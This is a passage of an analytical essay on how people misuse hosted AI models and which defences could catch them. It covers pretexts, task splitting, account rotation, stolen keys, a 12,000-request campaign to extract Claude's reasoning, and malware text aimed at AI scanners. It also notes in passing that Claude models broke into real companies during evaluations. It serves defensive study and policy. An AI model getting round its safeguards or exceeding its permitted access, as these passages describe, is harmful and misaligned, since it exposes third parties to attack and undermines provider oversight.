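This reply is especially strong for hosted language models. An intruder can't easily test thousands of attempts against a company's network monitor and see the results, but anyone with an account can send a chatbot thousands of messages and read the replies. The absence of gradients in real attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody searches for jailbreaks. Real attackers do try to manipulate AI models with simple text. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reported that some malware contained text probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine it.

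Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how attackers behave against the defences of the time. If simple tactics stop working, some attackers will give up and others will develop better ones. A defender who prepares only for the tactics in past reports may be unprepared for the second group.

### Would anyone notice an advanced jailbreak?

The strongest objection is that misuse reports may be missing the most advanced jailbreaks. Clumsy actors are easier to detect, and a jailbreak that evades a classifier also removes one of the main signals that would lead investigators to the user's account.

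Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 900 with simple tactics and 100 with advanced jailbreaks. If the provider catches 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, it will find 90 simple cases and one advanced case. Advanced jailbreakers would be 10% of the misusers but only about 1% of the people caught. A report that selected a few dozen of the cases found could easily leave out the advanced one.

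The hidden group may not be large. A jailbreak gets someone past a content safeguard, but investigators also find people through payment details, tips from other companies and unusual volumes of activity. Anthropic has caught several capable state-backed groups, and they mostly used ordinary methods to get help from Claude. The logs that Cisco Talos recovered from threat actors' own computers also point to simple tactics. But skilled hackers can be careless with their accounts, and the Talos logs may mostly come from people who were careless with their computers, so neither source covers people who are careful with both.

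The most careful actors may also not need jailbreaks. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to Riley. This would have kept the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models. A group that can do this has less reason to work on defeating a hosted model's safeguards, unless it needs abilities that only hosted models have. Some of the misuse that goes unseen may therefore involve unmonitored models rather than sophisticated jailbreaks.

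### A company that searched like a red team

Real misusers sometimes search systematically for ways around safeguards. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an unnamed AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to extract the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the developer then reused those techniques in a larger campaign to copy the model.

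This is very close to how an automated red team works. It also fits the prediction that elaborate searches should appear in repetitive work. Copying campaigns can involve hundreds of thousands of exchanges or more. At the rate of Zhipu's ten-day campaign, a test of 12,000 requests would take less than four hours. A test that large makes sense if the result works for the rest of the campaign.

The case is less informative about hackers and fraudsters. The developer wanted Claude's reasoning on ordinary tasks, so a success did not mean Claude had given dangerous advice. AI developers also employ experts who know how models work, and the accused companies had large supplies of accounts. Anthropic does not say how many requests succeeded, and outsiders can't check its claims. But if the claims are right, low success rates and the risk of losing accounts did not deter the developer.

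Anthropic also says copiers developed new techniques as it improved its defences. This is some evidence against Creo's view that attackers and defenders are not in an escalating arms race, at least when the attackers are companies. In February, Google (2026) similarly reported that it had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly, but had seen frequent attempts by private-sector organisations to extract its models' abilities.

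### Has anyone had a breakthrough against frontier models?

In its May 2026 report, Google wrote that threat actors had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". Google meant that the models were harder to compromise than the software around them, not that nobody was getting past the models' safeguards. The statement comes from a section on attacks against AI systems, and the next sentence is about attackers who hid malicious code in software that connects to the models.

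The same report describes hackers who used false expert roles to steer models past safeguards, so "core security logic", which Google did not define, can't mean every refusal. Google's statement could be true if hackers often evaded safeguards in small ways but had no general method of defeating the models. It also covers only what Google had observed, so the objection about undetected jailbreaks still stands.

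Later in the year, Google emphasised changes in automation. Riley reported that in September Google said people were doing less of the work in attacks, though it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Google titled its November edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The headline finding, according to Arghire (2026) in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, was that an AI framework had turned software flaws into working attacks by itself.

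Google's assessment of automation therefore seems to have changed between September and November. But a framework that attacks victims autonomously can still rely on an old pretext, a stolen key or an open-weight model, so these findings leave open whether anyone has made the kind of breakthrough Google meant in May.

### What data would settle the matter?

Developers could publish figures for a random sample of confirmed misuse instead of selected notable cases. For each case, they would record the subject, how the user got past each safeguard and what first led investigators to the account. If elaborate jailbreaks were rare even among cases that came from outside tips, that would be better evidence that real misuse seldom involves them than their absence from today's reports. The sample should include cases where the user didn't need to evade anything, since these may be the most common.

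A sample that doesn't depend on developers' detection would be even better. Security firms and police sometimes recover attackers' own AI logs from servers and computers. Developers could check what share of these attackers they had already caught, and compare the share for those who used advanced jailbreaks with the share for those who didn't. This would measure how much more likely developers are to catch clumsy actors, though it would still miss people who leave no logs.

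When a red team discovers a new jailbreak, the developer could also search its stored records to see whether anybody had used it before. Any earlier use would show that misusers had been ahead of the testers. If the search found none, that would be reassuring about that jailbreak, but only for the period the records cover, which may be as short as 30 days.

An experiment could test whether the risk of a ban, rather than something else, explains why misusers and red teams use different tactics. Researchers could ask several red teams to complete the same simulated fraud or intrusion, giving some teams unlimited accounts and others only one. They could also vary how often the task required an answer that the model is supposed to refuse. If teams with one account relied on pretexts and task splitting while the others searched for jailbreaks, the fear of losing an account would explain much of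 the difference. If all the teams used pretexts and task splitting until those stopped working, that would suggest misusers rarely need anything better.

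## Which defences do these tactics call for?

Each tactic in the misuse reports hides a fact that a safeguard needs. A pretext, for example, hides who is asking and whether they have permission. Stricter refusals can't recover that information because it was never in the request, so the provider has to get it elsewhere.

| Tactic | What it hides | Defence that could reveal it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
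| Pretext | Who the user is and whether they have permission | Identity checks and trusted access programmes | Honest people who can't qualify lose out |
| Task splitting | What the requests add up to | Review of a stored history | Privacy |
| Account rotation and reseller relays | Which accounts belong together | Linking accounts by infrastructure and behaviour | Mistaken links to innocent users |
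| Stolen keys | That the sender isn't the key's owner | Short-lived keys, and alerts on spending and behaviour | Work for customers, and interrupted services |
| Switching models | What the user asks other companies' models | Sharing between companies | Privacy, and errors that spread |

### Checking who is asking

A trusted access programme vets users before they begin work, rather than relying on claims in their prompts. Applicants prove who they are and describe what they do, and the provider relaxes some safeguards on their accounts. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since October.

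| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
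| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Members can still have requests refused. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. For Blue members, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. It also keeps them on GPT-6 Astra, unless the member belongs to an organisation approved for Red. Most Blue members therefore can't currently get the large improvement OpenAI measured when it tested GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue.

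The checks get stricter with each tier. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent evidence of client work. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

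Under these rules, a person who claimed to be hunting bug bounties, as the hacker in the Mexican case did, could get only Defense Access. Penetration testing requires the next tier, which individuals can't join.

But the checks don't establish that a network's owner has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic relies on the red team's confirmation, and OpenAI's terms limit members to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A provider could ask for more direct proof. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask the applicant to publish a code that only the site's owner could put there. A similar check could work for tests of public websites, but it would be harder to apply to internal networks and would slow people responding to an emergency.

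Some criminals could also pass an identity check using their real identities. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected two genuine bug bounties and, if that claim was true, could have shown Anthropic a respectable record. But the affiliate would also have had to hand over a passport or similar document, which would give investigators a name. That risk may deter some criminals whom the check would not screen out.

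### Two toxin projects

Pretexts are especially hard to judge in biology because a researcher's stated purpose can be true and the results still dangerous. Anthropic described two such cases in its September 2026 report.

In the first case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then a system that generated improved versions. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis, and some of the toxins were under export controls because they could be used as incapacitating agents. The researchers apparently understood the risk, since they cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design. The work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international compliance assessments had raised concerns about the same class of toxins.

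In the second case, a researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, again mostly for stated medical purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe these two subjects vaguely. The researcher may have been trying to hide something dangerous, but scientists also leave details out of reports to protect unpublished work. Anthropic does not accuse either researcher of intending harm.

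Anthropic's biology classifier largely let both projects proceed. The company had built it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these users were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concluded from these cases that classifiers alone can't separate benefit from harm in such work and that only trusted users should get the most advanced biology capabilities.

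The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. Anthropic knew a good deal about both researchers, including their links to state programmes, but still could not say what they intended. An identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed that their work was basic or defensive science, and could have honestly said so on an application form.

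Trusted access lets a provider choose institutions that supervise their staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show that its research fits its mission. The terms also cover controls against insider misuse, a named person to oversee access, and a duty to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse or unauthorised access. Such outside review could reveal a suspicious project that a classifier would miss. But it depends on the institution being honest, and a state weapons laboratory could also have strong internal controls.

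OpenAI has other biology programmes for more sensitive work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks help with weaponisation. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

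Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos models with safeguards suited to biological research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the first participants had enrolled, in partnership with the US government. Participants remain subject to all other safeguards, such as those on hacking.

### What verification costs

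A trusted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to register a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that can't be copied. A thief who has only the member's password can't sign in. OpenAI first announced this rule for September, along with its government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key protects the sign-in, so malicious software on a member's computer might still use a session the member has already opened.

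Much of the burden of verification falls on independent researchers. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover the most offensive work, although many people find software flaws without working for a security firm. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

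These concerns are reasonable, but access restrictions based on them can exclude defenders who face the same attackers as everyone else. A hospital in an excluded country may have to protect itself without the models that its attackers use through a relay.

Verification mistakes can be hard to appeal. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. It apologised but did not guarantee they would regain access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but leaves honest applicants with little idea why they failed.

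Applicants also give up privacy. They have to trust the provider, and any company that checks documents for it, with passports and photographs that would be valuable to identity thieves. Anthropic also makes data retention a condition of its cybersecurity programme, unless an organisation already has an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

Extending these checks to all users would be far more intrusive, and providers don't currently have the information they would need. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

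### Linking accounts

Identity checks cover a small group of users who want special access. To deal with split work and rotated accounts among everyone else, a provider has to identify which accounts belong together.

Accounts can be linked by infrastructure, such as a shared server or payment card, or by behaviour, such as identical standing instructions, the same project files or similar working hours. The Iranian developer who split spyware into web-development tasks used free accounts in 16 organisations on Claude, each with a single operator. Monitored separately, those organisations could have looked like 16 small users with unrelated projects.

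A link between accounts proves less when more people share it. Suppose a group controls ten accounts that all connect through one server. If the server is commercial and carries 5,000 accounts, a random account on it is very unlikely to belong to the group. If it is private and carries only 12, most of its accounts belong to the group. Now suppose all ten accounts also share a habit found in 1% of other accounts, whichever server they use.

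| Server | Chance that an account on it belongs to the group | Chance if the account also has the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, 5,000 accounts | 0.2% | About 17% |
| Private, 12 accounts | About 83% | About 99.8% |

Combining weak links can therefore help a lot, but even with two matches on a busy server, the provider is more likely to be wrong than right. Relays make this harder because several companies may use one relay's accounts, so shared infrastructure may identify the supplier without showing which customer sent a request. The provider then has to tell customers apart by the content and style of their requests.

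Acting against the whole organisation behind a set of accounts, as Anthropic tries to do, stops the operator from moving to the next account, but it makes mistakes more harmful. In one case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. There was a good case for closing all nine if the same people controlled them, but if some belonged to colleagues who only shared an office or a server, closing those accounts would have punished people who weren't involved in the drone project.

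The same case shows that an old account is not necessarily safe. The group created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the drone work until mid-May.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Linking accounts can require a provider to examine large numbers of innocent conversations. Clio, a system that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, reduces how much people have to read. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small and describes each remaining group. Analysts can browse these descriptions to see what people use Claude for.

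Anthropic used this approach to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' prompts had a similar structure. To remove such a network, investigators have to trace the pattern back to the accounts, which gives up some of the privacy that the summaries protected.

Clio's privacy rules also limit what it can find. Dropping small groups stops analysts from identifying someone by an unusual problem, but it can also hide a single spy whose project is unlike anything other users are doing. The method is therefore much better suited to finding mass-produced spam, scams and propaganda than to finding a lone weapons researcher.

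### The dispute over stored records

All of these methods need stored records, which a provider doesn't have for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI also offers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps most customer content out of its abuse logs.

The virology platform in Anthropic's report shows how a misuser can exploit this. The platform sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content from Anthropic. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that also had zero data retention.

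Honest customers have good reasons to want it too. Banks and law firms told Anthropic and OpenAI about legal and contractual duties that make it hard to leave data with another company. A business that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules on privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports may also restrict who can read a flagged conversation. Records a provider never stores also can't leak if somebody breaks into its systems.

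Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets at least 30 days of data storage as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, although Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described Anthropic as backing away from the requirement. The temporary exemption for eligible customers generally covers only their own internal applications. This restriction matters because an intermediary can give the same privacy to people the provider has never vetted, as the virology case shows.

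Both companies' longer-term answer is to let automated systems search records that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic has since announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI already requires Private Safety Processing for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, with zero data retention.

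The two systems differ in who learns about a problem. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide whether to act. OpenAI says customers can then share more if they want to appeal. Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. That works well if the customer is the victim of a stolen key or a rogue employee, but badly if the customer is running the fraud. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting eligibility and by keeping its classifiers and other enforcement systems running on all traffic.

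Even with full logs, a 30-day retention window limits which requests a provider can connect. If someone waits six weeks between two parts of a project, the provider may have deleted the first part before the second arrives. Providers could keep short summaries or warning signs for longer, which would reveal less about users than complete conversations, but a summary may omit a detail that later matters.

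### Protecting keys

Stolen keys call for different defences because the account's real owner has done nothing wrong. The quickest defence is to find exposed keys before thieves do. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, scans public code for secret keys and alerts the companies that issued them, which can then cancel them. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps showed that many keys are exposed elsewhere, and providers could search the same apps.

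Cancelling a key that anyone can find online is usually the right choice even if it interrupts the owner's service, since the owner would have to replace it anyway.

A provider can also make stolen keys less useful by limiting how long keys work. In Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, members at the lowest tier must replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they can't use long-lived keys at all. Anthropic recommends a method in which the customer's software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. One of the keys that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole worked for roughly three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless the affiliates could steal the replacement from the same place.

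OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to API requests from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who copies a customer's API key to another computer can't use it there, but an intruder who controls one of the customer's own servers might still get through.

Spending alerts catch some of the remaining thefts. If a small business normally spends $50 a day and a thief adds $500, the day's bill is 11 times its usual size and the owner should notice quickly. The same theft adds only 2.5% to the bill of a large company that spends $20,000 a day, which the company could easily mistake for a busy day. A hard spending limit caps the loss but may also shut down the owner's service.

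For large customers, a change in how a key is used is a better sign of misuse than the size of the bill. A key that has only been used to answer questions about hotel bookings should not suddenly be used to scan networks. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials and sends them to the customer, who can tell better than Anthropic whether a new project is genuine.

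Customers have to do much of this work, because only they can remove keys from their apps or find out how an intruder got in. Under OpenAI's biology terms, most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone outside the company brings a claim over use of their access credentials that broke the terms. This gives customers a strong incentive to be careful, but a small laboratory may be unable to afford good security or those costs. Providers can help by making the safest kind of credential the default.

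### Sharing between companies

When a misuser moves to another company's model, that company may see only a new customer making an ordinary request. If the first company shares a server address, a payment pattern or a description of the operation, the second can recognise the misuser.

Anthropic alerted other companies to misuse in several of its 2026 cases. It notified the companies whose models had filled other roles in the dating-app fraud, and those whose platforms were also being used by weapons developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a more formal arrangement in 2025, under which its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses specific to advanced AI.

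It is hard to tell how well sharing information between AI companies works. Anthropic warned the affected companies about the virology platform, but the platform could still send its biology requests to more permissive models. Those companies may not have acted, or the platform may have found others that Anthropic had not contacted. Sharing information also does not prevent misuse of an open-weight model that someone runs privately.

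The law limits what companies can share. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of a cyberattack. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The act lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. Congress wrote it for cyberattacks, so it suits sharing the address of a server that controls malware much better than sharing details of a dating fraud or a grant application. European data protection law requires companies to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share only what the purpose requires.

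A shared warning can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly identifies a researcher as a criminal and two others ban them because of its warning, the researcher loses access to most of the best models at once. A company that receives a tip can avoid this by investigating it and making its own decision. That would also reduce the antitrust risk, since competitors that agree to refuse a customer may face more legal trouble than competitors that only exchange warnings.

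### Where a single answer could do great harm

Most of these defences work after the model has answered. An investigator who connects ten accounts can close them, but can't take back the answers they already received. That may be acceptable for a romance scam, because stopping the operation still protects future victims, but it is too late when the answers contain instructions that could help someone cause an epidemic.

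Providers treat the two differently because the chance of malice that justifies a refusal depends on the potential harm. Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest request costs its sender $10 in lost time. If answering a malicious request would contribute $10,000 of harm, refusing makes sense only when the chance of malice is above about one in 1,000. If the harm would be $1 billion, refusing makes sense above about one in 100 million, so a provider should block many requests that are almost certainly innocent.

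Anthropic followed this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested the model could give malicious users capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The company knew that blocking so much would frustrate honest users, but according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

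In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. This should mostly help people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Fable still refuses professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and passes those requests to Opus 5.

Opus 5, the fallback model, drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable in biology, so the fallback probably reduces the risk. But a dual-use researcher who loses access to Fable still gets substantial help.

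Content classifiers also protect against misuse when identity checks fail. A verified scientist may have bad intentions, or a thief may take over a verified scientist's account. In either case, a classifier that blocks weaponisation requests from everyone is the remaining obstacle. This is a good reason for the trusted programmes to keep blocking some requests.

Anthropic restricts a narrower range of requests in cybersecurity, where a single answer is less often catastrophic. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits go to an Opus model. With these and other changes, the cybersecurity safeguards interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than the previous version did.

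### Testing a whole campaign

Red teams could test these defences together by imitating a campaign instead of trying to get one forbidden answer. The developer would give a team a budget, several weeks and a goal, such as building a fake online shop or breaking into a simulated company. The team could open new accounts, split up the work, buy access from a relay that the testers had set up, or steal a key from a customer who had agreed to it. Most of the developer's investigators would not know about the test.

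Banks already run similar exercises. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, testers attack a bank's live systems as real attackers would, and most of the bank's defenders do not know about the test.

The most useful result would compare how long a provider takes to detect a campaign with how long the campaign needs. If a provider has a 5% chance of noticing a campaign each day, it would catch about 79% of campaigns within 30 days, but a criminal who needs only three days would finish undetected about 86% of the time. The results have to include undetected campaigns, because an average over only the detected ones would make the provider look faster than it is.

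Testers should also measure what happens after the first ban:

- how many of the team's other accounts the provider finds
- how long the team takes to get back in
- how much useful work it completes before and after the ban
- how many honest users with similar projects the provider flags by mistake

The last measure needs a comparison group of real security testers, students and programmers doing legitimate work. Without this group, a provider could get a high detection rate by banning everyone who looks unusual.

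No developer seems to have published a test in which a team kept returning with new accounts while investigators tried to find it. Published tests cover parts of this scenario. Researchers have run detectors on simulated histories that span several sessions, and OpenAI has tested a system that combines signals from separate conversations. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, as well as automated tests by the security company Gray Swan.

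Such a test would be expensive and would need careful limits. The simulated victims would have to be isolated, since Claude models broke into real companies during Anthropic's evaluations. Developers would also want to keep some results private, since knowing how the testers avoided detection would help real misusers. They could still publish the share of campaigns they had detected by each day without revealing how they detected them.
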